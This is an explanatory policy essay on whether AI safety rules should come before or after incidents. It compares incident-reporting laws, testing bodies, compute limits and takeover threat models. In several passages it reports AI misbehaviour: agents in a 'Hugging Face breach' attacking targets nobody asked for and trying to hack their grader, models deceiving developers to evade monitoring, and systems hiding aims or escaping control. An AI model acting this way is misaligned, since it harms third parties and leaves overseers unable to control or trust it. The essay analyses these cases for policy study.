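In a phishing attack, a criminal tricks an employee into giving away a password or other access. Each task, such as reading public profiles or writing a friendly message, may look innocent, and the harm comes from how the attacker combines them. A model that drafts a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that controls on the model will either block legitimate work or fail to stop the attacker. They put more trust in email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which engineers and companies improved over decades of real attacks.

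Early rules can also lock in categories that turn out to be wrong. A law that labels every use of AI in insurance "high-risk" would treat software that reads scanned forms the same as software that rejects claims. If a law distinguishes only between fully automated decisions and all others, companies have little reason to try new kinds of partial oversight.

The maritime record gives this some support, since the lifeboat rules proposed in 1911 would have let the Titanic carry fewer boats than the rules then in force did. But rules written after a disaster can also be flawed, as the unstable double-hulled tankers showed.

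People also often know about a hazard before it causes a disaster. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that ordinary safety science still applies to AI, and they regard talk of an AI apocalypse as a distraction. But they find that people knew of the hazards behind disasters such as Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and that organisational, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. In such cases, an accident makes people more likely to act but teaches them little about the hazard.

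### What early restrictions cost

In the 1990s the US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide, so it restricted exports of encryption software and proposed compulsory "backdoors" so that it could always read private messages. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan use this example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) to show what a government can lose by restricting a technology because some people will misuse it.

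Restrictions can also weaken defence. Programmers use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software. If developers train their models to refuse this work, programmers lose the tool, but determined attackers can still train their own models. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would work for long, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They say a government that seriously tried to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to control open-weight models and online access to capable models, and would probably need more powers with each advance.

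Licences and bans would leave fewer companies making the leading models. When many products depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said that the leading labs wanted complicated safety rules that only they could follow, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). He also accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

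A rule can be worth having even if a company profits from it. DuPont gained from the limits on CFCs, which also protected the ozone layer. The charge that leading labs want strict rules to keep out rivals also fits some proposals better than others. The heaviest duties in the California and New York laws fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so most start-ups escape them. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. That opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that leading labs generally want strict rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, after eight members of Congress had called the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

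### What a small failure can teach

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of learning from failures. American regulators kept their rules light, gathered evidence and retained the power to revoke a company's licence. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, which was a large part of why it fell behind. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. But regulators could revoke Cruise's licence only because they had required one, so even this example depends partly on a pre-emptive rule.

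Car crashes are also unusually easy to learn from, because they are visible and investigators can usually trace their causes. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, which is one reason they want governments to collect evidence early.

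Computer security is a more mixed precedent. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. Companies responded with automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful, and say that AI puts schools, hospitals and power grids at risk unless governments pay for better defences.

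People learn nothing from small failures if they dismiss them. The Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, caused several deaths and injuries in the 1980s. According to Kroll and colleagues, operators and regulators ignored or discounted the incidents because of overconfidence and poor risk assessment.

### An agency to investigate AI incidents

Learning from failures therefore needs someone to report them, find out why they happened and change the rules. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, designed a system for this. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and takes extreme risks more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The regime would work as follows:

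1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", much like the safety case for an oil platform. It claims, for instance, that the model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, and backs this with test results.
2. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident, even if it does no harm. The developer must report it within 24 hours of discovering it.
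3. If harm could still spread, a government agency coordinates the response.
4. The agency may then investigate the root cause, with access to the developer's documents and to the model.
5. It can order all relevant developers, including those not involved in the incident, to improve their safeguards.

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a non-expert intercept and alter communications within critical infrastructure, then finds the model helping someone carry out such an attack on an electricity substation. The developer has to report this because it casts doubt on the claim, and does not have to work out first whether a disaster was likely.

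This definition gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests the agency could review each case before release and require broad claims, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

The design borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and biological research. In 2024 a nuclear operator in Connecticut notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. The commission can also change its rules after an incident. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, it started a research programme that produced new fire rules in 1980. After Three Mile Island it stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. In aviation, the NTSB investigates accidents and a separate body, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), makes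 the rules.

The new rules came five years after the Browns Ferry fire, which would be too slow for AI because developers can release several generations of models in that time. An agency that could issue binding orders straight after an investigation should be faster. Ortega also expects the regime to tighten as models become more dangerous, which would make it a planned safety ratchet. But it isn't purely reactive, because developers must make their case before release. It is designed to cover only models that the public can use, although Ortega says developers could write similar cases for internal use.

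### Reporting duties in California and New York

Two state laws already contain the reporting part of such a system. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as any of four events:

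- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

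A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading human control; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

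| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Annual public-sector summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
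| Regular review of the law | Which models and developers it covers | Any part of it |

The reports can be very short. A developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it briefly and says whether it involved internal use. Both states keep the reports confidential and summarise them each year without naming companies. In New York, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

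The definitions leave out most of the small failures regulators are supposed to learn from. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories require actual harm. To decide whether the deception category applies, a developer must already know whether the model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased, which a report should help officials find out. According to Mission Local, a California official told legislators in August 2026 that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. By contrast, the nuclear operator in Connecticut had to report a fault that had hurt nobody.

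Arnold and Llerena would require reports of surprising events, including those that reveal security failures or advanced abilities in biology or hacking. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to refine the definitions as they learn. Newsom's office says that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But SB 53's annual review concerns only which models and developers the law covers, so changing what counts as an incident would take a separate effort.

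### Voluntary tests that later become compulsory

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a middle course in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026). The United States would set up a standards body that the industry mostly funds and the federal government oversees. He models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers.

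The body would choose benchmarks to identify frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before being deployed in the American market. The body would update its tests regularly, perhaps every three months, and could tighten the system if the danger grew, including by coordinating a slowdown among the leading labs.

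The IMO is following a similar sequence with its code for autonomous ships. Demis Hassabis wants to move much faster with his proposed AI watchdog, and in July 2026 he hoped to have it working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Under this plan, the compulsory rule depends on evidence that the tests work, so it doesn't need a disaster first. But Hassabis does not say who would decide that they work, or by what standard. Testers can check whether a test detects an ability they already know about, but it is much harder to show that the test would catch the cause of a disaster nobody has seen. Small failures in models that had passed would be some of the best evidence of gaps in the tests, so this plan also benefits from good incident reports.

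According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to skip the voluntary stage and create a federal agency, modelled on the FAA, that could block a release from its first day. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) describes the Hassabis plan as more likely to win President Trump's support, because his administration has repeatedly rejected a licensing regime. An obvious weakness of the Hassabis plan is that AI companies would pay for the body that judges their products, although Hassabis would include independent experts on its board.

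### Why failures might arrive small first

A policy of learning from incidents assumes that AI will fail in small ways before it fails in large ones. This assumes more than that most failures will be small. Suppose one serious AI failure in 100 is irreversible, and that failures come in random order. The chance that at least one of the first 20 is irreversible is then 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. The chance is lower if lessons from the early failures make later ones safer, or if something causes the small failures to come first.

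Narayanan and Kapoor think that small failures come before large ones because of the way organisations adopt technology. Before a company trusts a system with important decisions, it tries the system on less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, people will shut it down and redesign it long before they trust it with more serious tasks. They also expect market pressure to help, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

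A system might instead behave well until it has enough power to do serious damage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem. Developers test for it, and they can also examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it. If a deceptive system went undetected, it would still face barriers such as financial controls and well-protected infrastructure.

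These reasons apply better to accidents than to deliberate misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology gradually. Their 2025 essay also leaves out military AI. Gradual adoption offers less protection inside the labs because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, developers are usually the first to use their most capable models, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face breach, for example, involved an unreleased model in an internal test.

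Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. They admit that some policies they favour, such as releasing models openly, would make a superintelligent system harder to control. They therefore advise governments to pursue those policies cautiously and be ready to change course, though people who expect an irreversible failure doubt there would be time to change course.

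## The case that AI rules cannot wait for the first disaster

Advocates of pre-emptive AI rules mostly accept that accidents made ships and reactors safer, but they doubt that an AI disaster would offer the same chance to learn. After the Titanic sank, Lord Mersey could question survivors, and shipping companies could fit more lifeboats to their other liners. An AI disaster might leave nobody to hold an inquiry, or no way to act on its findings.

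### Failures that allow no second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal. It would either wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In the second case, people could survive the failure but be unable to repair it.

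Bostrom lists Chernobyl and Bhopal, along with car accidents and epidemics, among the hazards that people have learned to handle by trial and error. Humanity as a whole recovered from all of them, terrible as they were. He calls the reactive approach ("see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience") unworkable for existential risks. Governments would have to anticipate the threat and make the sacrifices needed to prevent it. He also suspects that people fear such disasters too little because nobody has witnessed one. One of his examples of an existential risk is a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals that is told to solve a mathematical problem. It turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

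Physicists once had to assess such a risk in advance. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of them worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't find out by trial and error, so they did the calculations and concluded that it would not happen. But they had well-tested equations, and nobody has anything comparable for predicting how an advanced AI system will behave.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say engineers can test their methods and correct their mistakes only before an AI system becomes able to overpower humanity. After that, the methods have to work on the first try, on a system more powerful than any the engineers have tested. A space probe poses a similar problem, because engineers can test it for years on the ground but cannot reach it to repair it after launch.

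Whether engineers really get only one attempt depends on how abruptly AI systems change. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, most lessons should carry over, and engineers get a long series of attempts, each slightly harder than the one before. But if a new system can do things its predecessors could not, such as hide its aims from its testers, even many failures in weaker systems might teach engineers little about it.

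David Krueger thinks ships and reactors are the wrong comparison for another reason. Politicians could mostly wait for a shipwreck or a meltdown before acting because their own lives were not clearly at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and a smaller disaster might not come first. He prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

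The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the details, and by the 1980s they had tens of thousands of warheads between them. Nuclear history supports Krueger's point that leaders can take a danger seriously before they see it. But both sides kept building weapons that could bring about their own destruction, because each feared what the other would do with a lead.

### The odds of surviving ten lessons

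Shipping has had far more than ten instructive disasters since 1912. Suppose AI regulators needed only ten to learn from, and each disaster had an independent probability *q* of being irreversible. The chance that none of the ten would be irreversible is (1 − *q*)^10.

| Chance that a failure is irreversible (*q*) | Chance of surviving ten failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent |
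| 5 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 11 per cent |

No shipwreck could do irreversible harm to humanity as a whole, so governments could learn from any number of them. If each AI disaster had a 5 per cent chance of being irreversible, a policy of learning from disasters would have about a 40 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible failure within ten disasters.

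The formula assumes that *q* never changes and that the failures are independent. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic says it is wrong to think of AI as having "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on how carefully developers train, examine and hold back their models.

The chance of survival changes a great deal if *q* changes from one failure to the next. Suppose *q* starts at 20 per cent and people learn enough from each failure to halve it. The chance of surviving ten failures is then 65 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if *q* stays constant. Most of the remaining danger comes from the first two failures, before the lessons have had much effect. But if *q* starts at 1 per cent and rises by two percentage points after each failure, because models become powerful faster than they become safe, the chance of surviving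 ten failures is 34 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if *q* stays constant.

The failures may also share a cause. Suppose *q* is either zero or 20 per cent for all ten failures, with both equally likely. The chance of surviving all ten is then 55 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if *q* were 10 per cent, the average of the two. Survival would also be evidence of safety, raising the probability that *q* is zero from 50 per cent to about 90 per cent. That evidence applies to the next system only if it resembles the earlier ones.

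### When delay is worth its cost

A second calculation is about delaying the technology itself. Suppose a developer can deploy a new AI system now or study it first. Deploying a safe system is worth 10, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is dangerous and deploying it brings a loss. Studying the system first reduces the payoff by 2 whether or not it is safe, and always reveals any danger, so the developer never deploys a dangerous system.

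| If the system is dangerous, the loss is | Value of deploying now | Value of studying first |
|---|---|---|
| 10, and repairable | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| 200, and permanent | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |

The developer does better to go ahead and fix whatever breaks if the loss is repairable, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but far better to study first if the loss is permanent and large. With these odds, the better choice changes when the loss reaches 20, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 20 is as bad as losing 2 for certain.

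But delay helps only if people can learn about the danger without a disaster. Suppose the study finds a real danger only half the time. Studying first is then worth −3, which is better than the −11 from building without studying but worse than the zero from not building. The study would have to find the danger at least 65 per cent of the time to make building worthwhile. Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares all take the danger seriously, but Amodei wants to slow down while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop. Much of their disagreement is about whether research will find and fix the problems in time, and Amodei is much more confident that it will.

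Amodei gives his reasons in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. Slowing down to study them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study this behaviour directly. He believes an extra year or two of this research, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

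Amodei's main evidence is the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was therefore able to learn from an incident that did little harm, which is what the case for delay requires.

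On this argument, delay is most useful while models are capable enough to study but not yet capable of irreversible harm. That period could be short. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

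### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

People who would wait for incidents before making rules assume that governments will still be able to impose them afterwards. Barnett asks in *The Closing Window* (2026) whether they could, even if the major governments all agreed that AI had become too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads.

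The paper starts from a plan for an international limit on AI development:

1. States ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power.
2. They move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
3. They track chip production, so that new chips go only to those data centres.
4. They restrict research that would let developers train powerful models with less computing power.
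5. They let other states verify all of this.

People could keep using existing models. The plan concentrates on training, which is much easier to police. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run.

Barnett then lists 15 developments that could make the plan harder or impossible to carry out and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
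|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to defeat the monitoring |
| Training limits | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI | Training spread over many small sites; failure of the limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; a less orderly balance of power | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

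More efficient algorithms would gradually undermine any limit on computing power. Estimates of the yearly drop in computing power needed for a given ability range from threefold to sixtyfold. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 400 after five years at the slower rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the faster rate. Inspectors might easily find a site with 100,000 chips, but not one with 30.

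Training a dangerous model causes a separate problem even if the developer never releases it, because nobody knows how a government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and training normally produces many copies.

Tankers were much easier to regulate after a disaster than AI models would be. The United States could take 25 years to remove single-hulled tankers from its waters because each one was a large ship that had to come to a port or an offshore transfer point to be of any use. Governments could not do the same with a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

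Kapoor and Narayanan start from some of the same facts as Barnett but reach the opposite conclusion. They doubt that restrictions can hold for long, so they would spend the effort on defences. Barnett takes the difficulty of control as a reason to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Governments lose little when restrictions stop being workable if defences can always keep up, but otherwise a government that waits for proof may have no effective rule left to adopt.

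Barnett also warns that nobody can see the points of no return in advance. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before they train it. The paper therefore advises governments to act early and keep their options open:

- require new AI chips to report their location
- encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips
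- keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places
- make developers report their models' abilities
- begin exchanging information with China

Barnett describes the costs of these steps as relatively small, but the steps would give governments considerable control over who can use powerful computers. Export controls on chipmaking equipment, which Barnett wants to use to keep production concentrated, already fall heavily on China, whose cooperation the plan needs. The advice to act early because nobody can see the limit also gives no basis for choosing when to start, since it would have applied just as well five years ago.

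### A danger nobody can measure

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe still vary widely. According to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the researcher Paul Christiano says AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace and calls for a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, think the risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero.

People can disagree about the probability of danger and still agree that some delay is worthwhile. If the danger would cause a permanent loss of 200, and a study that always works costs 2, studying first is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 per cent. Someone who puts that chance at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent should both want the study.

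However, this argument depends on the size of the loss, and nobody knows what number to put on human extinction. If the number is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance would justify almost any precaution, and the same reasoning would apply to made-up dangers. So the argument also needs evidence that the danger is real. Misbehaviour such as the Hugging Face breach provides some, although critics of the argument blame the breach on poor security.

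Under the precautionary principle, which is common in environmental law, governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when delay may have irreversible consequences. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large the risk is, and that lawyers still debate what the principle requires. Even if the duty exists, it doesn't specify whether a government should require tests, impose a delay or ban the technology.

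### The victims of precaution

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything. If governments must avoid any step that could cause serious harm, they must also avoid regulation, which can do the same. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on one danger and ignore the dangers of guarding against it.

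Amodei argues for slowing down but also gives an example that counts against it. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by 90 days would result in about 1.5 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by about one in 5,500. If we also count future generations, as Bostrom does, an even smaller reduction would justify the delay. But if nobody learned anything during the delay, it would save no lives to offset those deaths.

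Sunstein accepts some precaution. When a harm might be catastrophic and irreversible, he would have governments pay extra to keep their options open, provided they also consider the costs and dangers of doing so. He points out that precautions can cause irreversible losses too, so the irreversibility of a harm is not enough to decide whether to take them. Bostrom partly agrees. He accepts that people must act on their best estimate of a risk, but warns that stronger forms of the precautionary principle easily become simplistic.

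### Rules that misfire

Early rules can also be bad. This objection is especially strong when a failure would be irreversible, because regulators could not correct the rule afterward. Regulators learned that some double-hulled tankers were unstable after several tipped at terminals without causing a major disaster. A flawed rule for superintelligent AI might appear to work until it led to an irreversible failure.

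Rules for tracking AI chips or testing AI models depend less on correctly guessing how AI will fail than detailed technical standards do. Governments could also relax or repeal these rules if the danger turned out to be small, as the United States eventually relaxed its limits on exporting encryption. They might not, however, because safety rules tend to be easier to tighten than to loosen.

Choosing what to limit is also difficult. Amodei suggested in September that governments might limit the computing power that developers use to make their models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds, which would block models that reached a certain level of ability without matching safety measures, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Thresholds reward developers for making models safer, whereas a limit on computing power only slows development. But inspectors can count chips, while Barnett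 warns that standard tests often miss important abilities.

### Amodei's plan

In November 2026, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier of AI. He opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The law would have five parts:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
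2. **Outside testing.** A government agency or licensed testers would look for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or stop a training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside the companies with access like that of employees, as some bank supervisors do.
4. **A waiting period.** Developers could not immediately use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation.
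5. **Capability thresholds.** An agency would stop the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

The power to stop training is the largest departure from the incident regimes in California and New York, under which officials mainly learn what has already gone wrong. It would apply before a dangerous model existed, when Barnett thinks restraint is still practical. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

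The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Developers have used AI for routine parts of this work for years. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that it helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The count doesn't show how serious the problems were, but it is some evidence that a company can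 learn from a delay without a disaster.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then delay this by only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

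On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay may be shorter, because researchers could use older AI systems to keep improving models while they waited.

Outside testing has limits too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four levels of confidence that an audit of an AI company could provide. Audits at the time reached only the lowest level, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels was yet feasible. An agency with the power to stop a training run might therefore lack the evidence to decide when to stop one. Embedded evaluators should help, since they can see more of a company's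 work, but they still have to recognise a danger that nobody has encountered before.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. On the day Amodei published it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which would rise only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh points out that their proposal includes no waiting period, role for government or means of enforcement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump would still have to sign any bill.

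## Whether a smaller AI disaster would come first and be acted on

People who would write AI rules in response to incidents assume that AI will cause smaller, repairable harm before it causes irreversible harm, and that governments will act on the smaller harm in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a smaller AI disaster would come first, and that people would act on it if it did. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might say they urgently needed to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

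*Preparing for a warning shot* is more optimistic that a warning will come. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that AI would go from seeming fine to taking over with little in between. AI's abilities have since proved uneven, and progress may be slow enough for a system to misbehave in public while it is still too weak to do lasting harm. This is compatible with much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, since they also expect any warning to come from a weak system. The two sides disagree more sharply about how people would respond.

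### Eight criteria for a useful warning

In 2026, researchers who support a halt to frontier AI development listed eight criteria a warning shot would have to meet to bring about effective limits. The table applies them to a cyberattack in which someone uses AI to help disrupt a service such as power, water or fuel.

| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
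| Likelihood | The event could plausibly happen | Met: hackers have already attacked power and fuel networks, and AI agents can now do much of the work |
| Timeliness | It happens while governments can still prevent something worse | Probably met, since the tools already exist |
| Emotional force | People notice it and feel it | Met if the attack interrupts daily life |
| Suddenness | The harm arrives within a short time | Doubtful: attacks may become more common little by little |
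| Surprise | It goes well beyond what people expected | Doubtful: experts and films have predicted such attacks for years |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Probably met: AI agents often leave traces, such as working faster than a person could |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful: many would want more AI for defence |
| A ready response | Advocates already have a workable policy to propose | Partly met: draft laws exist, but no system for halting AI development |

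Past cyberattacks suggest that disruption to daily life makes more of an impression than technical sophistication. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol, prices rose and the White House stepped in.

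Backlash is the hardest criterion to meet. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which an AI agent had done most of the work, and said that the same abilities made its model crucial for defence. Many voters would probably find that argument persuasive after an attack on a power grid. If a hostile government were behind the attack, it would draw most of the anger instead of AI developers.

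Whether a government has a response ready after an attack depends more on its preparation than on the attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that governments should build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, before they have the political will to use it. Without one, a government that wanted to act after an attack would probably do whatever was easiest, such as fund cyber defence.

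The criteria set a high bar because they were written with the aim of halting the race towards superintelligence. An attack that led only to better-protected water systems would fail the backlash criterion, though Narayanan and Kapoor might consider that outcome a success. The Exxon Valdez spill would also have failed at least one criterion. The public did not turn against shipping oil by sea, but Congress still passed a strict law on how it was done.

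A pandemic started with AI's help would easily meet the criterion of emotional force. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. But AI's role might be hard to prove. Researchers still dispute where the COVID-19 virus came from, and proof that someone had engineered a new virus would not show that AI had helped. An AI company might find the evidence in its records, unless the attacker had used a downloaded model or spread the work over several accounts. Doctors would also be using AI to fight the disease, so many people might see AI as part of the cure. A severe outbreak could also occupy governments for a year or more while AI development carried on.

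Yudkowsky and Soares add that COVID-19 did not even lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, though a ban would have affected only the few laboratories that do this work. They think the issue may now be harder to settle than before the pandemic, because it has become more political.

### Why a warning might not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a different reason for pessimism. It models two rivals, such as the United States and China, each close to deploying human-level AI. Whoever deploys first wins nearly everything if the system is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is not.

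Let *V* be the value of the prize, *p* the chance that the system is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each side, and *I* the cost of deploying. The payoffs are:

- for the side that deploys first, *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- for the side that comes second, −(1 − *p*)*D*

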